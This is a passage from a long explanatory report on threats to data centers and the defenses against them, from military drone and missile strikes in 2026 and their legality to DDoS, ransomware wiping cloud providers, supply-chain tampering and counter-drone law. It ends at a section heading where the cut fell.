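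Governments that put military work in commercial data centers must also do what is feasible to protect civilians from attacks, which may mean using separate buildings. South Korea built a dedicated defense data center, so a North Korean cyberattack on it did not affect civilian services. Israel argues that commercial clouds offer computing power that government sites can't match. The Israeli military reportedly kept intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in 2025. UNIDIR warns that such arrangements could spread a war to neutral countries, because an enemy might want to strike data centers there.

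#### Were the strikes lawful?

Less than two weeks after the first strikes, Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) judged that they were probably war crimes. Just Security found too little public information to reach a definite verdict. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that commercial data centers may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances, but that probably not all of the ones Iran hit did. The more cautious position is sensible as long as nobody outside the armies and Amazon knows what was on the servers. Still, if Fars gave the real reason for the Bahrain strike, Iran didn't know enough to attack legally.

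Ukraine called its strikes on Yandex a response to Russia's attacks, but Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects. To justify the strikes, Ukraine would have to show that each site contributed to Russia's war effort. It might be able to do so for the Sasovo site, which is in a machine-tool plant with alleged links to the defense industry. Russia would have to show the same for its targets in Kyiv, and its statement that data centers process military intelligence doesn't show that any particular building did.

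These rules would not settle whether the United States or China could lawfully attack the other's AI project in peacetime. The UN Charter generally prohibits using force against another country except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself be considered an act of war. Few governments would accept that today, since the Charter allows self-defense against an armed attack and training a model is not one. Some countries claim a right to act first when an attack is imminent, but it would be hard to prove that an attack was imminent from the existence of a data center.

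### Law, retaliation and lack of means

The law strongly restrains individuals because police can enforce it. Pendley also lacked the means to carry out his plan, and his search for explosives led him to the FBI. Ransomware gangs have the means and often live where foreign police can't reach them. They avoid destroying data centers mainly because it isn't profitable.

The law restrained armies much less in 2026. Iran and Russia claimed military reasons for their strikes, apparently to look lawful, but produced no evidence. A court might eventually punish a commander, but commanders have more immediate concerns during a war.

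Fear of retaliation didn't stop Russia or Ukraine either. Russia's strikes in September led to Ukraine's in October, and Russia destroyed another Datagroup site later that month. When two countries are already bombing each other, a threat to bomb data centers does little more to deter them. The threat of retaliation restrains the United States and China much more, because they still have a great deal to lose. Neither is publicly known to have physically attacked the other's data centers. Covert cyber sabotage is harder to rule out, because both the attacker and the victim might keep it secret.

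Many sites are protected because many of their enemies lack the means to attack them. Iran's drones could reach the Gulf but not Indiana or Tennessee, where some of the largest AI data centers are. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data center can do very little about a bomb from an F-16. Only a few dozen air forces have F-16s, however. Long-range drones are much cheaper than fighter jets, and Ukraine used them to reach sites hundreds of kilometers inside Russia. As more countries acquire these drones, distance will protect fewer data centers.

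## How can a cyberattack stop a data center, and what prevents it?

Hackers can attack a data center from far away because anyone with an internet connection can send it traffic and its administrators may log in remotely. Hackers have repeatedly stopped online services by flooding them with traffic or stealing administrators' access. They could also interfere with a building's power and cooling or tamper with equipment before it arrives, but most evidence of these risks comes from other industries.

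### Floods of traffic

On November 8, 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API began failing intermittently. OpenAI applied a fix within 40 minutes, but the failures returned. That evening, OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), reported traffic resembling a denial-of-service attack. OpenAI closed the incident the next afternoon, about 25 hours after opening it.

OpenAI at first blamed the disruption to ChatGPT on exceptionally high demand, according to INCIBE's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and accused OpenAI of bias over the war in Israel and Gaza. In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group.

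DeepSeek restricted new registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Its R1 model made it famous that same week, so a rush of genuine users may have caused some of the problems.

Floods of traffic like these can stop a chatbot without shutting down the data center, whose chips sit idle but undamaged until the traffic clears.

The main defense is to send traffic through a filtering company first. The company receives it at many sites around the world, so that no single site has to absorb all of it, then discards whatever looks fake and passes on the rest. A chatbot's operator also needs to limit how much each account can ask, because answering a question takes far more computing than sending a web page.

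Filters have to handle very large attacks. In the third quarter of 2025, Cloudflare, a large American filtering company, recorded an attack that peaked at 29.7 terabits per second, enough to fill almost 300 links of 100 gigabits per second. It came from Aisuru, a network of one to four million hijacked devices. In September 2025, attack traffic against AI companies rose by as much as 347% in a month, but without the starting level, that percentage doesn't show how large the attacks were.

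The trend since then has been erratic. Cloudflare blocked 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first half of 2026. The number rose by 519% between the first quarter and the second, from about 130 to about 805. Cloudflare reported that these attacks then fell by nearly 69% in the third quarter, to roughly 250, while short, small ones surged. It thinks police action may be part of the reason. Cloudflare sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the threat, but it also reported the fall.

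Filtering creates a new risk because many services depend on the same few companies and can fail together. When Cloudflare failed in November 2025, ChatGPT was among the services that became hard to reach. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack by the Aisuru botnet, then found an internal fault, according to IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure*.

### Stolen administrator access

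Cloud companies control thousands of servers from a few management systems. An administrator can use these systems to copy, restart or delete a customer's server remotely, and so can an intruder who has taken over the administrator's access. Taking over this access is the best-documented way for hackers to stop a data center's services, and it has worked several times.

At 4 a.m. on August 18, 2023, ransomware shut down everything at the Danish hosting company CloudNordic, including its website and its customers' email. The company refused to pay a ransom. It could not recover the data, and most of its customers lost everything they had stored there, according to a translated report by Hummelmose (2023). ITPro's *‘Worst case scenario’ ransomware attack cripples Danish cloud provider* reported that the attackers had reached CloudNordic's administrative systems, apparently while the company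 was moving servers between data centers.

The attackers encrypted both sets of CloudNordic's backups, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting company customers lose all their data following ransomware attack*. The same happened to its sister company, AzeroCloud. Data Center Dynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack* cites Danish press reports that hundreds of companies were affected, and quotes the director of both firms as expecting to have no customers left.

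#### Three attacks in autumn 2026

Three years later, ransomware hit a much larger company, IDC Frontier, a cloud subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank. The attack, at about 3:40 a.m. on October 7, 2026, stopped virtual servers belonging to 495 companies and local governments. The servers were in four of the six zones in one region near Tokyo, so a customer with copies in two zones could have lost both. The ransomware did not hit the company's other regions, but IDC Frontier switched off the customers' control panels there too while it checked them.

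IDC Frontier initially expected the data in the four zones to be very hard to recover. A week later, it found it could retrieve backups for 194 of the 495 customers, or 39%. All 194 had used its snapshot feature, which saves a copy of a disk as it was at a particular moment. 春夏冬 (2026), in *IDCFクラウドのランサム被害、495社のうち194社でバックアップ取り出し可能に 第6報で提供再開*, notes that the company did not mention prospects for the other 301. The company later blamed a flaw in open-source software and planned to restart in stages, according to INTERNET Watch's *「IDCFクラウド」が不正アクセスの調査結果公開、データ流出は「ありませんでした」* (2026).

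On the night of November 1–2, attackers broke into the Russian hosting provider Beget and used its management systems to run programs that erased the cloud servers and one kind of backup. The damage reached Russia's product-labeling system and a city government's website (Antoniuk, 2026, *Cyberattack wipes cloud data at major Russian hosting provider Beget*). The attackers don't seem to have wanted money, and nobody had publicly claimed the attack by November 4. Beget still had more than 1,000 servers to inspect by hand that day.

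At first, Beget believed that a second kind of backup, made file by file, had survived. On November 6, SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reported that the company could provide these copies to only half of its virtual-server customers. Even those customers had to wait while Beget matched each backup to its owner, because the attack had also destroyed the records linking them.

Beget had already restored all the dedicated servers that customers managed themselves, but only 40% of those it managed for them. It hasn't explained the difference, but one likely reason is that its management systems, and therefore the intruders, had less control over the servers customers managed themselves.

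A fourth company, ActiveCloud in Belarus, lost only parts of its cloud in a ransomware attack. It disclosed the attack on November 10 and had its main services back by November 13, according to *Ransomware attack on Belarusian cloud firm disrupts businesses for days* (Antoniuk, 2026).

| Company | What the attackers did | What happened to the backups | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudNordic, August 2023 | Encrypted all servers | Both sets encrypted | Most customers lost all their data |
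| IDC Frontier, October 2026 | Encrypted systems in four zones | Retrievable for 194 of 495 customers | Restart in stages planned after three weeks |
| Beget, November 2026 | Erased the cloud servers | One kind lost; the other usable for half of virtual-server customers | Cloud being rebuilt from scratch |
| ActiveCloud, November 2026 | Encrypted parts of the cloud | Not disclosed | Main services back within days |

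The list is incomplete. In *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a shutdown at Rackspace, an American company, later in November.

#### Backups that an intruder can't delete

The best protection against deletion is a copy that the company's ordinary administrators can't change. Some storage systems prevent anyone from erasing a file before a set date. A company can also keep a copy offline, or in an account with separate passwords at another provider. It can require two people to approve any large deletion, which makes one stolen account much less useful to an attacker.

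In June 2017, NotPetya, a wiper that the United States and Britain blame on Russia's military, spread through the shipping company Maersk's network and destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that controlled who could log in to what. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline, and it helped Maersk recover. The company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

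An offline copy protects the data but doesn't keep the service running. Over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link, copying back 1,000 terabytes takes about 22 hours, and copying back 100,000 terabytes, roughly what Meduza estimated that Yandex lost, would take three months. The company must first remove the intruders, or they can erase the restored servers too.

An AI developer can easily keep a copy of its finished model on a drive in a safe, but its account records and customers' conversations need the same protection as any other company's data.

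### Building control systems

Hackers could also shut down all the servers in a building without accessing the servers themselves, by taking over building controls such as those for cooling and power. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that "people aren't thinking about that".

During a heat wave in July 2022, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down equipment in London. No hackers were involved, but hackers have manipulated similar systems elsewhere. In 2021, intruders locked the operators of a German office building out of most of its lights, shutters and motion detectors. According to *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to developers, attackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026, and the stores had to throw food away.

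However, no well-documented attack has stopped a commercial data center this way. TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* reported in August 2026 that a criminal group claimed to have stolen 600 gigabytes of documents from CyrusOne, a large data center operator, including diagrams of its facilities. The group wanted $13 million, and nothing suggests that any site stopped working. *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, by the consulting firm BRG, describes an attack on a data center's doors and cooling, but presents it as a "case study-style scenario" and doesn't name a real company. The danger is therefore still an inference, though a fairly strong one.

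The basic defense is to keep building controls on a separate network with no direct connection to the internet or office computers. Complete isolation is inconvenient because suppliers want to monitor and repair their equipment remotely. An operator can allow remote access only when a repair requires it, or install a one-way link that lets temperature readings out but no commands in. WilmerHale advises developers to find out, before buying a system, whether it can communicate with the outside world and with whom.

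Staff should also be able to run the cooling and power by hand. Safety devices that don't depend on the control network can limit the damage. For example, chips shut themselves down when they overheat, so an attack on the cooling is more likely to interrupt the service than to destroy the hardware.

### Tampered equipment and updates

A data center operator buys servers, chips and cooling equipment from many suppliers, which have their own suppliers. Any of them could deliver a part or firmware (the basic software built into a device) that someone has altered.

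There is no confirmed public case of altered hardware stopping a data center. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips in Supermicro servers used by Apple, Amazon and others. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. But tampering with hardware on a large scale is possible. In September 2024, thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded in Lebanon because Israel had secretly supplied the devices with explosives hidden inside.

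There is much stronger evidence of attacks through tampered software. NotPetya first spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it stopped servers at Maersk and many other companies. In 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The spies wanted information and left the networks running, but they could have used the same access for sabotage.

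In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. A malicious update could affect as many machines and be harder to reverse.

Operators guard against compromised parts by buying through known channels, inspecting samples and configuring servers to reject firmware without the maker's digital signature. But a signature only proves who issued an update. SolarWinds, for example, unknowingly signed the malicious update itself. WilmerHale also recommends tracing where equipment and its firmware are designed, made, updated and serviced, and who ultimately owns the supplier.

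Installing updates on a few machines first is a better safeguard against mistakes and sabotage, because the rest keep running if something goes wrong. It would probably have prevented OpenAI's outage of December 2024, when a new monitoring program overwhelmed hundreds of server clusters. The delay is risky when an update fixes a serious flaw, because hackers can exploit the flaw on every machine that hasn't been updated yet.

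### Volt Typhoon and the networks around a data center

In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that Volt Typhoon, a group they tie to the Chinese state, had broken into US communications, energy, transport and water networks. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies said the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war, for example over Taiwan.

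Volt Typhoon has not been caught cutting off a city's power, so the warning is based on the hackers' apparent aims. The agencies argued that the hackers' targets made little sense for ordinary spying. A local water company, for example, has few secrets, but a hostile army might want to stop its pumps. According to the security company Dragos, the hackers were inside the network of a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days and collected information about how the grid operated.

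China denies any involvement. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the hacks at a private meeting with American officials, who took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. This account would support the agencies' explanation, but it depends on how the American officials interpreted an ambiguous conversation.

The most direct danger to a data center is that hackers could cut off its electricity or water without entering its network. Generators and water tanks would keep it running for a while, but many of the largest AI sites have too little backup power to run at full load. Hackers may also be inside data center companies' own networks. In June 2025, the news site Nextgov reported that US agencies considered Digital Realty, one of the world's biggest data center companies, a likely victim of Salt Typhoon, the group that spied on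 telephone companies. Neither group is publicly confirmed to have shut down a data center.

Dormant hackers are hard to find because they often use stolen passwords and the network's normal tools, so their activity looks like an administrator's everyday work. Defenders can look for logins at unusual times or from unusual places, replace old routers that no longer receive security fixes, and change passwords regularly so stolen ones stop working. In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had removed Volt Typhoon's software from hundreds of such routers in American homes and small offices. This made the hackers' work harder but didn't remove them from the utilities they had already entered.

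### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for AI security deals with theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. It defines five levels of protection by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Cost of a typical operation |
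|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and company insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no company could yet reach level five, and that doing so would take years of work and government help. Some AI developers have since used the scale in their policies. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended a RAND level for each dangerous ability that its future models might develop, with stricter levels for models that could automate AI research. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has been working out what level five would require in practice.

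Many of RAND's measures would also hinder sabotage. An intruder needs access whether the goal is to erase a model or copy it, so it helps to have fewer administrators, check for disloyal employees and hire outside experts to attempt break-ins. Checking suppliers also helps against both copying and sabotage.

Some defenses against model theft don't prevent sabotage. For example, a company can limit how fast data leaves the building. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives the company time to notice. This limit wouldn't stop an intruder from deleting the model, because deleting it doesn't require sending it anywhere.

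RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely guarded systems, because every extra copy gives thieves another chance. This could even make sabotage easier, since somebody who wants to destroy the model would have fewer places to attack. A high score on RAND's scale therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI service will stay online. A company can protect against both theft and sabotage by encrypting a few offline copies and storing them far apart, as long as it doesn't lose the key.

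### What do the companies say about their protection?

AI developers' public statements have also mostly concerned theft. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve some kinds of access. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and similar groups, and did not claim they would stop a state determined to target the company. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had started using fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms, and that it kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked outside connections unless staff approved them.

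These measures sound sensible, but outsiders can't easily judge how well they work. The companies have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, and they also have an interest in sounding secure.

Cloud operators disclosed even less. In April 2026, Amazon declined to discuss its security with Bloomberg Government, and the Data Center Coalition, which represents companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, didn't respond. According to the article, the owner of the building protects the site and the company using the servers protects the data. Erich Sanchack, who runs the data center services company Salute, compared his industry to a road builder that doesn't control the vehicles on its roads.

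The comparison is fair for theft, since a tenant can encrypt its files, but less convincing for sabotage, because the tenants of a shared building all depend on the same cooling system. They need to know who can log in to that system, even if someone else owns it.

### Has AI given attackers an advantage?

AI can help hackers find flaws and write malicious code, and it can help defenders find the same flaws first. There is good evidence that it has made hackers faster. In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although its output sometimes included made-up passwords or exaggerated findings. The hackers were stealing information rather than shutting down systems.

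WilmerHale expects AI tools to help less skilled attackers in particular. That would matter most to small hosting companies, which have fewer security staff than Amazon or Google. But neither Beget nor ActiveCloud has disclosed how its attackers got in, so outsiders can't tell whether they used AI.

Defenders struggled in 2026 because finding a flaw had become much quicker than fixing it. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, made this point in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Suppose a company learns of 1,000 flaws a month and can safely fix 600, more than it ever did before. After six months it still has 2,400 known flaws open, and hackers need only one that leads to something important.

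This probably favors attackers for now, though their advantage may shrink if AI becomes as good at testing repairs as it is at finding flaws. Most defenses against a wiped data center don't depend on fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. An offline backup, for example, works just as well whether or not the intruder has an AI model.

### Why an outage alone proves nothing

In mid-November 2026, so many American institutions had computer trouble within a few days that people suspected a cyberattack. The table lists the explanations offered at the time, from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and, for Microsoft, EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

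| November 2026 | Institution | Effect | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft | Microsoft 365 disrupted for almost 24 hours | Technical fault |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | All US flights grounded for hours | Cable replacement overloaded an older system |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed transactions at several banks | Software bug |
| 16 | United Airlines | Some flights delayed | Technology issue |
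| 17 | NSA | Slow classified internal network | Routine maintenance |
| 17 | Apple | Payments, App Store and iCloud problems for some users | Internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | Customers unable to sign in | Technical issue |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate failures related to maintenance and technical changes, and that no state had coordinated them. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained the failures. Both could be right, because investigators can rule out an attack before they understand every fault.

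Seven outages in one week are more or less suspicious depending on how often outages normally happen. Suppose that large American institutions have an average of two newsworthy outages a week, all independent of each other. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events, a week with seven or more would occur about once every four years, or about every seven months if the average were three. A shared cause other than hacking, such as a rush to install security fixes, would make clusters even more common. Journalists also pay more attention to small failures after a big one. On November 17, only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems.

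In a similar coincidence on September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all failed at about the same time. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to the companies that rent capacity there, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic is one of those companies, so the "infrastructure issue" it blamed for Claude's failure may have started in Memphis. OpenAI attributed its first round of problems to its own routing error, which it fixed in 34 minutes. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

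Companies can also mistake an attack for something else. OpenAI first attributed the flood of traffic in November 2023 to its popularity, and Yandex initially described a drone strike as a power outage. An outside observer who sees only that a chatbot has stopped answering can't tell whether a hacker or a bad update caused it. Investigators need evidence from inside the system, such as logins that no employee made, programs that no employee installed or commands to delete data. Beget's engineers, for example, found malicious files on their servers.

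## How are data centers protected against intruders, bombs and drones?

Data centers have fences, guards and locked doors because network defenses can't stop an intruder from walking up to the servers and unplugging them. Designers intended these mainly to stop thieves, spies and trucks, but the worst damage in 2026 came from the air. Fences don't stop drones, and many countries don't allow a building's owner to shoot them down.

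### From the road to the server rack

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises businesses on physical security, recommends several layers of protection. Its *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* offers two models for arranging them, and the choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about force or stealth.

The layers have to delay an intruder who uses force until police arrive, and only the delay after someone detects the intruder counts. Suppose that the fence, walls and doors would delay an intruder for eight minutes and that police need six minutes to arrive. The police will get there in time if a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, but not if nobody notices the intruder until only two minutes of obstacles are left.

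The second model concentrates on detection close to the equipment, because a spy wants to leave unnoticed. NPSA recommends it for classified government data, but it can also help against insiders, who have a legitimate reason to pass through the outer layers.

The outermost layer is distance from public roads, which is the best protection against a vehicle bomb. As a rule of thumb, if the distance doubles, a bomb has to be about eight times as large to produce the same pressure at the wall. The AT&T building in Nashville stood on a downtown street, so it had almost no distance from traffic. A new AI campus on open land can have much more.

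Vehicle barriers enforce that distance. Under a common American standard, a barrier rated M50 has to stop a 6,800-kilogram truck traveling at 50 miles per hour. An M30 barrier has to stop the same truck at 30 miles per hour, when it has about a third as much energy. Barriers also help against accidents. In 2007 a truck hit a transformer and cut the power to a data center in Dallas. The backup generator worked, but two chillers failed to restart and the company had to take customers' servers offline. MSP Channel's *Why physical data centre security is as important now as ever* calls this a data breach, but the incident it describes is an outage, with no theft of data.

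Fences, cameras and guards come next. In a 2020 video, Google described six layers of security at its data centers, from signs and fencing at the edge of the property to a room where staff destroy old disks. The company says fewer than 1% of its employees ever enter one of its data centers. Microsoft says it checks people's identity with biometrics and screens them with metal detectors. Amazon says it grants access only for a stated reason and a limited time. These are the companies' own descriptions, so they are better evidence of what the companies intend than of how well the security works.

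Identity checks also have to cover people in uniform. In December 2007, men dressed as police officers talked their way into a London data center, tied up the staff and stole computer equipment. Many data centers now have entrances with two sets of doors that let in one person at a time, so nobody can follow an employee inside.

In a shared building, some of the people inside work for other customers. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* warns that strangers may be in the same hall as a customer's equipment. Many customers therefore rent a locked cage or a separate room. Employers also check the backgrounds of staff and contractors, and escort visitors.

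| Layer | Designed mainly against | Little help against |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and vehicle barriers | Truck bombs and crashes | Aircraft, insiders |
| Fences, sensors and guards | Thieves and trespassers | People with a valid pass |
| Identity checks and single-person doors | Impostors | Employees who misuse their access |
| Locked halls and cages | Other customers and their contractors | Loss of the building's power or cooling |
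| Staff vetting | Insiders | Outsiders who use force |

Britain's guidance for owners, *Data Centre Security*, covers seven kinds of risk, including the supply chain and the "meet-me rooms" where different companies' networks connect. Data Center Dynamics thought that experienced operators would find the advice too general to be much use. That criticism is fair, but the guidance may be more helpful to customers, who often don't know what to ask. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises operators to give customers details of their security under a confidentiality agreement before they sign a contract. Everyone else, including chatbot users, has to rely on the company's assurances.

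### What do data center ratings measure?

Data center companies often advertise their Uptime Institute tier, which rates the redundancy of a facility's power and cooling from I to IV.

| Tier | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|
| I | Dedicated power and cooling equipment, including a backup generator |
| II | Some spare equipment, such as an extra generator or chiller |
| III | Staff can take any part out of service for maintenance while the servers keep running |
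| IV | The servers keep running after any single equipment failure |

Sales material often attaches an availability percentage to a tier rating, such as 99.982% for Tier III and 99.995% for Tier IV, which would mean about 95 and 26 minutes of downtime a year. The Uptime Institute removed such figures from its standard in 2009 because a tier describes a building's design and can't be used to predict how well people will run it.

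A high tier offers some protection against a small attack. Tier IV requires duplicate systems to be in separate compartments, so that one fire can't destroy both. But the compartments can be in the same building, and the tier doesn't measure whether the building's roof could withstand a drone. A Tier IV data center could be easier to destroy than a Tier II one in an old bunker.

Some other standards cover security. The European standard EN 50600 has separate grades for availability and protection, and its strictest protection class limits access to a room to named employees who need to be there. Auditors who certify a company under ISO 27001, an international information security standard, check that it has assessed its risks and follows its own procedures. Certification under either standard does not mean that a building would survive a military attack.

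### What works against drones and missiles?

The Council on Foreign Relations says data centers are vulnerable because they are large, their locations are fixed and their systems depend on each other. Reinforcing the server halls alone is therefore not enough to protect them.

Russia has had to work on this problem faster than most countries. In October 2026 its digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers from drones. The full document isn't public, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes* (2026), but the newspaper Kommersant saw it. The guidance divides important data centers into three categories:

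- K1 sites are strategic. Damage to one could interrupt key government functions for an hour or more.
- K2 sites support important regional or industry systems, which an attack could disrupt for at least four hours.
- K3 sites are corporate data centers whose loss would be serious for individual organizations but not for the country, as Kommersant summarized it.

New data centers in Russia's K1 category should preferably be underground or in bunkers, while those in the other categories can be in ordinary buildings, according to Vesti's *Дата-центры в России разделят на три категории по уровню угроз* (2026), an article from a Russian state news site. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva reported that structures should protect the server halls, cooling and power from blast and fragments. For existing sites, the ministry recommends several layers of defense and making the buildings harder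 to see from the air.

#### Nets, concrete and rock

Russian operators have started putting up nets, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). A net or metal screen is supposed to catch a drone or make it explode before it reaches the equipment behind it. As with a truck bomb, a few extra meters between the explosion and its target can greatly reduce the damage.

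But nets have limits. Russia has also tried metal barriers and smoke screens around other infrastructure. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian oil company Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that many such defenses could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris. Oil and its vapors burn much more easily than servers, so a screen that is inadequate at a refinery might still protect a data center somewhat, though nobody has published a test that would settle this.

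Putting a data center underground, inside rock, protects it better. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof, for example, runs one in a Cold War bunker beneath Stockholm. But that site is tiny compared with an AI campus, and burying a gigawatt of computing equipment would be a far bigger project than reusing a bunker. Even an underground site needs power and network cables from outside and a way to get rid of heat. Building underground may well be worth the trouble for a government's most important databases, which need much less space.

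Separate buildings are a more practical way to protect a large campus. They can stop one explosion or fire from destroying everything, though they don't make a hit less likely. Yandex lost only part of its Kaluga site, for example. The benefit is smaller if all the buildings depend on the same substation or cooling plant.

#### Jamming and air defense

Radar, cameras and microphones can detect a drone, which gives staff time to take shelter. Jamming can then break the radio link to the drone's pilot or interfere with its satellite navigation. However, jamming does little against a drone that needs neither signal, and it can disrupt nearby phones and aircraft.

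Shooting drones down is more reliable, but it has to work against every drone. If a defense stops 95% of drones and 20 arrive, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This helps explain how the United Arab Emirates could intercept most of what Iran launched at it in March 2026 and still have two Amazon data centers hit.

Cost is another difficulty. An American Patriot interceptor missile costs around $4 million, while estimates for an Iranian Shahed drone usually range from $20,000 to $50,000. Armies are therefore buying interceptor drones, some of which cost only a few thousand dollars. In August 2026, the San Francisco startup Impact Drones announced a plan to offer autonomous interceptors to data centers, airports and power companies, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). The announcement isn't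 evidence that the interceptors work.

None of these cheaper measures would have saved the Datagroup site in Kyiv that a ballistic missile destroyed in October. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told Vesti that data centers might get their own jammers and anti-drone guns but would still need military air defense against missiles.

#### Is the protection worth the money?

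Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW, estimated that protection could add 5% to 10% to the cost of a site, Vesti reported. He considered this minor compared with the possible losses and months of downtime. Other industry sources expected prices for customers to rise by about 10%.

Whether Chustuzian is right depends on how likely an attack is. Epoch AI estimates that the building, land and utilities account for $12 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt-sized AI data center. Adding 10% to that $12 billion for protection would cost $1.2 billion, about 3% of the total. Leaving aside lost business, that would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of losing the whole site by more than about three percentage points over its lifetime.

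A data center near Moscow probably meets that condition easily, but one in Indiana probably doesn't, at least for military drones. The Indiana owner might do better to spend the money on backup power. The calculation would change if long-range drones became common among criminals or extremists.

### Who may lawfully stop a drone?

In the United States, a data center owner who buys a drone jammer may not be allowed to use it, because jamming can violate laws that protect radio communications and satellites. The law also treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime. Taking over a drone's controls can violate the main federal law against hacking. Even intercepting its signals to find the pilot may count as illegal wiretapping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

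For years, only four federal departments had clear authority to stop drones: Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*. In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which extended this power to state and local police. A federal rule that took effect on July 1, 2026 sets the conditions:

- Only trained and certified officers and agency employees may use the power. Contractors may not.
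- Officers who want to disable drones must complete a two-week residential course. A shorter online course covers detection and warnings.
- Officers must decide that a threat is credible before they act, and their response must be proportionate.
- They may use only equipment from an approved list, and must notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of activating a system that can disable drones.

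The rule does not let a data center's own guards stop a drone. Police can get a standing plan of up to 365 days for an important site, but someone certified still has to be on site. A drone flying at 60 kilometers per hour covers a kilometer in one minute, so police called after it is spotted would usually arrive too late. By July 1, the FBI's training center had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies, with priority given to cities hosting World Cup matches. The country has around 18,000 police agencies.

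The new power also expires at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews it, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). CTIA, which represents American wireless companies, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its decisions on counter-drone equipment. It argues that one of them conflicts with the commission's earlier interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Mobile operators have an interest in keeping jammers off their frequencies, as do people who might need to call for help during an attack.

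#### No-fly zones for drones

Private companies currently need a government sponsor to get a drone flight restriction over their property, according to the law firm Venable (2026). In May 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed letting owners of critical infrastructure apply directly. Data centers and network exchange points in the communications sector would qualify if their peak traffic reached at least one terabit per second. That threshold suits a site where many networks meet, but a campus that trains AI models might carry far less outside traffic and have to qualify under another sector, such as information technology.

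The FAA estimated that drone restrictions at just over 9,000 sites would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site. The cost is low because the restrictions are only lines on a map. The proposal gives owners no right to jam or destroy a drone, and an attacker would ignore it. But law-abiding pilots would stay away, so guards and police could take the remaining drones more seriously.

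#### Europe and Russia

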